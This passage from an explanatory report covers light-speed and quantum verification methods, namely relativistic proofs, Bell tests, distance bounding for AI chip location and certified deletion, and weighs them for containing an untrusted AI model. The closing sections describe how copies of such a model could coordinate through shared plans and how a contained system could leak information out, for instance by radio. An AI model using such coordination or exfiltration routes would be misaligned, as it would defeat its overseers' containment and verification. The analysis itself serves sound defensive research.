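| Alikhani and colleagues, long | 390 m | 1,300 ns | 840 ns | about 550,000 | 2 s |
| Alikhani and colleagues, short | 60 m | 200 ns | 192 ns | about 550,000 | 1 s |
| Weng and colleagues | 300 m | 1,000 ns | 940 ns | about 220,000 | 0.22 s |

(A nanosecond, or ns, is a thousandth of a microsecond. The reply times allow for clock errors.)

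The large number of rounds is necessary because a single round catches few cheats. Weng and colleagues used the same size of network, with 1,097 links. If no proper colouring exists, at least one link must be wrong, and dishonest provers can talk their way past a wrong link about half the time. One round therefore has at least about a 1 in 2,194 chance of exposing them. Over 219,400 rounds, their chance of surviving is about

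(1 − 1/2,194)^219,400 ≈ *e*⁻¹⁰⁰,

which is less than one in 10⁴³.

Alikhani and colleagues proved security only against provers who do not share entangled particles. Measurements on entangled particles can agree in ways that no shared list could produce, even though the particles can't carry a message. Making the 2020 protocol provably secure against provers who share such particles would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds with the known method, or 67,000 years at one round per microsecond. Weng and colleagues' protocol is secure against these provers and finishes in a fraction of a second.

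Bell tests, which check whether entanglement is real, make the most exacting use of the same separation. In one version, each of two stations receives a random bit and has to answer with a bit. They win by giving different answers if both received a 1, and by giving the same answer in every other case. Stations that share only a plan can win at most 75% of the time, while entanglement raises the limit to about 85%. A score above 75% is weak evidence of entanglement if one station could have learned the other's bit, or if the experimenters discarded rounds that went badly. Physicists call such alternative explanations loopholes.

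In 2015 Ronald Hanson's team at Delft University of Technology closed both loopholes in one experiment. Its stations were 1.3 kilometres apart, which left 4.3 microseconds to pick the random bits and record the answers. The team won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. The chance of doing that well without entanglement was about 4%, but two other teams got much stronger statistics later that year.

So the stations can coordinate their answers better than any plan would allow, even though the speed of light prevents them from sending each other messages. A verifier therefore can't rely on the speed of light to rule out coordination.

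### A fast reply comes from nearby

The speed of light can also show that something is close. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) gives the example of a person identifying themselves electronically at the entrance to a building. The computer at the door needs to check that the answers come from the person standing there, since an impostor might be passing its questions to someone far away.

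In distance bounding, the verifier sends an unpredictable question and times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

If a verifier receives a correct reply 200 nanoseconds after sending a question, the responder must be within 30 metres, because light cannot make a longer round trip in that time. For the same reason, the responder cannot have consulted anything more than 30 metres from the verifier after the question was sent. A slow reply does not show that the responder is far away, since a nearby responder can wait before answering.

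The main proposed use in AI is checking whether exported chips have ended up in forbidden countries. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged timing the most promising way to locate them. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies using a secret key that only it should have. The reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server, so officials can "rule out that the chip is further away", as an IAPS researcher says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

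*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that a rudimentary version of delay-based location checking has already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. It estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a system based on delays to its own servers. On 30 November 2026 it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them. The announcement doesn't explain how the tool measures location.

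Timing is much less precise over the internet than at a door. One millisecond of delay allows a distance of up to 150 kilometres, and most of the delay comes from indirect cables and busy equipment. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls timing combined with physical inspections the most feasible approach but warns of "significant shortcomings". According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

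How well the physical limit locates a chip also depends on what the verifier assumes about the signal. Assuming that it travelled in a straight line at the full speed of light gives a bound that nobody can cheat, but the area within that bound may cover several countries. Assuming typical internet delays gives a smaller area, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined owner could then make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

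The timing also identifies a key rather than the chip itself, and someone might extract the key from the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore suggest recognising each chip by its unique physical quirks. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

### Proof that data is gone

Quantum mechanics can also give a verifier evidence that somebody has destroyed data. Nobody can prove this for ordinary data, because a computer can copy a file perfectly, delete the original and produce the same evidence of deletion as a computer that never made a copy.

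An unknown quantum state generally can't be copied. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, used this to design an encryption scheme in which the holder of the ciphertext can prove that they have given up the chance to read the message. They compare it to returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had it and the key at the same time can't read what was inside, even if they get the key later.

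The sender encodes each random bit in a single photon, using one of two settings, "straight" or "diagonal". Measuring the photon in the same setting gives the right bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random bit and destroys the original.

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's setting | straight | diagonal | diagonal | straight | diagonal | straight |
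| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holder measures diagonally | random | 0 | 1 | random | 1 | random |

The sender uses the straight bits, 110, to disguise the message. If the message is 011, the sender XORs it with 110 and also sends the result, 101. The holder can't read the message yet because it doesn't know which photons are straight.

To delete the message, the holder measures every photon diagonally and returns all six results. The sender checks the results for photons 2, 3 and 5. If they are 0, 1 and 1, the holder almost certainly measured all six photons diagonally, since it couldn't tell those three from the others, and doing so destroyed the straight bits. A holder who secretly measured every photon straight, to keep the message, would have a 1 in 8 chance of passing. With 100 photons to check, the chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The real scheme also mixes many straight bits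 into each bit of the disguise, so that keeping back a few photons is useless.

Broadbent and Islam say that their scheme is feasible with current technology, since honest users only have to prepare and measure single photons or similar particles. But a holder who wants to delay choosing between reading and deleting has to store the photons undisturbed, which is difficult for more than a short time. Most of the published work since then is theoretical. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption and to senders with only ordinary equipment, with the aim of deleting files from a quantum cloud server.

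Certified deletion for homomorphic encryption also exists in theory. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes related work by Bartusek and Khurana in which a deleted message stays hidden even if the adversary later gains unlimited computing power. This would remove the risk that someone records an encrypted run today and decrypts it after a mathematical breakthrough. But computing on such data would require a powerful quantum computer, and certified deletion doesn't help if the holder received the key before deleting the data, because they could have already read the message and copied it.

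### What the light-speed guarantee depends on

The guarantee lasts only a short time. Two stations would have to be 300,000 kilometres apart, most of the distance to the Moon, to be isolated from each other for one second. For the week of the test case, they would have to be 181 billion kilometres apart, about 40 times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

Repeating the rounds doesn't lengthen the isolation. Weng and colleagues ran 220,000 rounds, starting one every microsecond, so news of one question could reach the other station at about the time the next question went out. The stations were therefore isolated for about a microsecond at a time, not for the full 0.22 seconds. This is harmless for a proof because each round has a new question.

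The verifier must also know where its stations are and what time it is at each. The GPS clocks in the long experiment by Alikhani and colleagues could be wrong by 174 nanoseconds, in which light travels 52 metres. Weng and colleagues cut this to 30 nanoseconds at each station, but they list confirming the provers' positions as an unsolved problem for real networks. The questions must also stay secret until the last moment. Weng and colleagues generated theirs in advance and stored them, so a verifier using the same method would have to trust that nobody had read them.

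The provers can prepare together, and in both teams' designs they must, because they need the same random numbers. Two copies of an untrusted model could carry the same detailed plan. They might also predict each other without any plan, as Yudkowsky argued about Christiano's copies.

The most serious limit for containment is that a fast reply rules out distant help arriving before the answer but does not rule out information leaving. A prover with a radio transmitter beside it could broadcast every question and answer across the city and still reply within 840 nanoseconds.

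### Light and photons in the test case

These methods contribute almost nothing to the test case. Light crosses 100 metres in about a third of a microsecond, so a message could leave a large building almost two trillion times during the week. The speed of light also can't isolate the three machines in Terrisse's proposal from one another, because they have to exchange messages throughout the run.

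Distance bounding could help show where a chip is, which is one small part of the argument. The verifier could put its own timing device next to the cluster and check that the chip signing an attestation report was within a few dozen metres. This would make it harder to pass off a machine in another city as one in the room. The chip would need special hardware to reply quickly enough, and the verifier would still be relying on the maker's key.

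Certified deletion seems more relevant, because the verifier wants to know that nobody kept a readable copy of the model. But the model's weights are ordinary data, so a quantum certificate could show that one encrypted copy was deleted while the original remained on a disk elsewhere.
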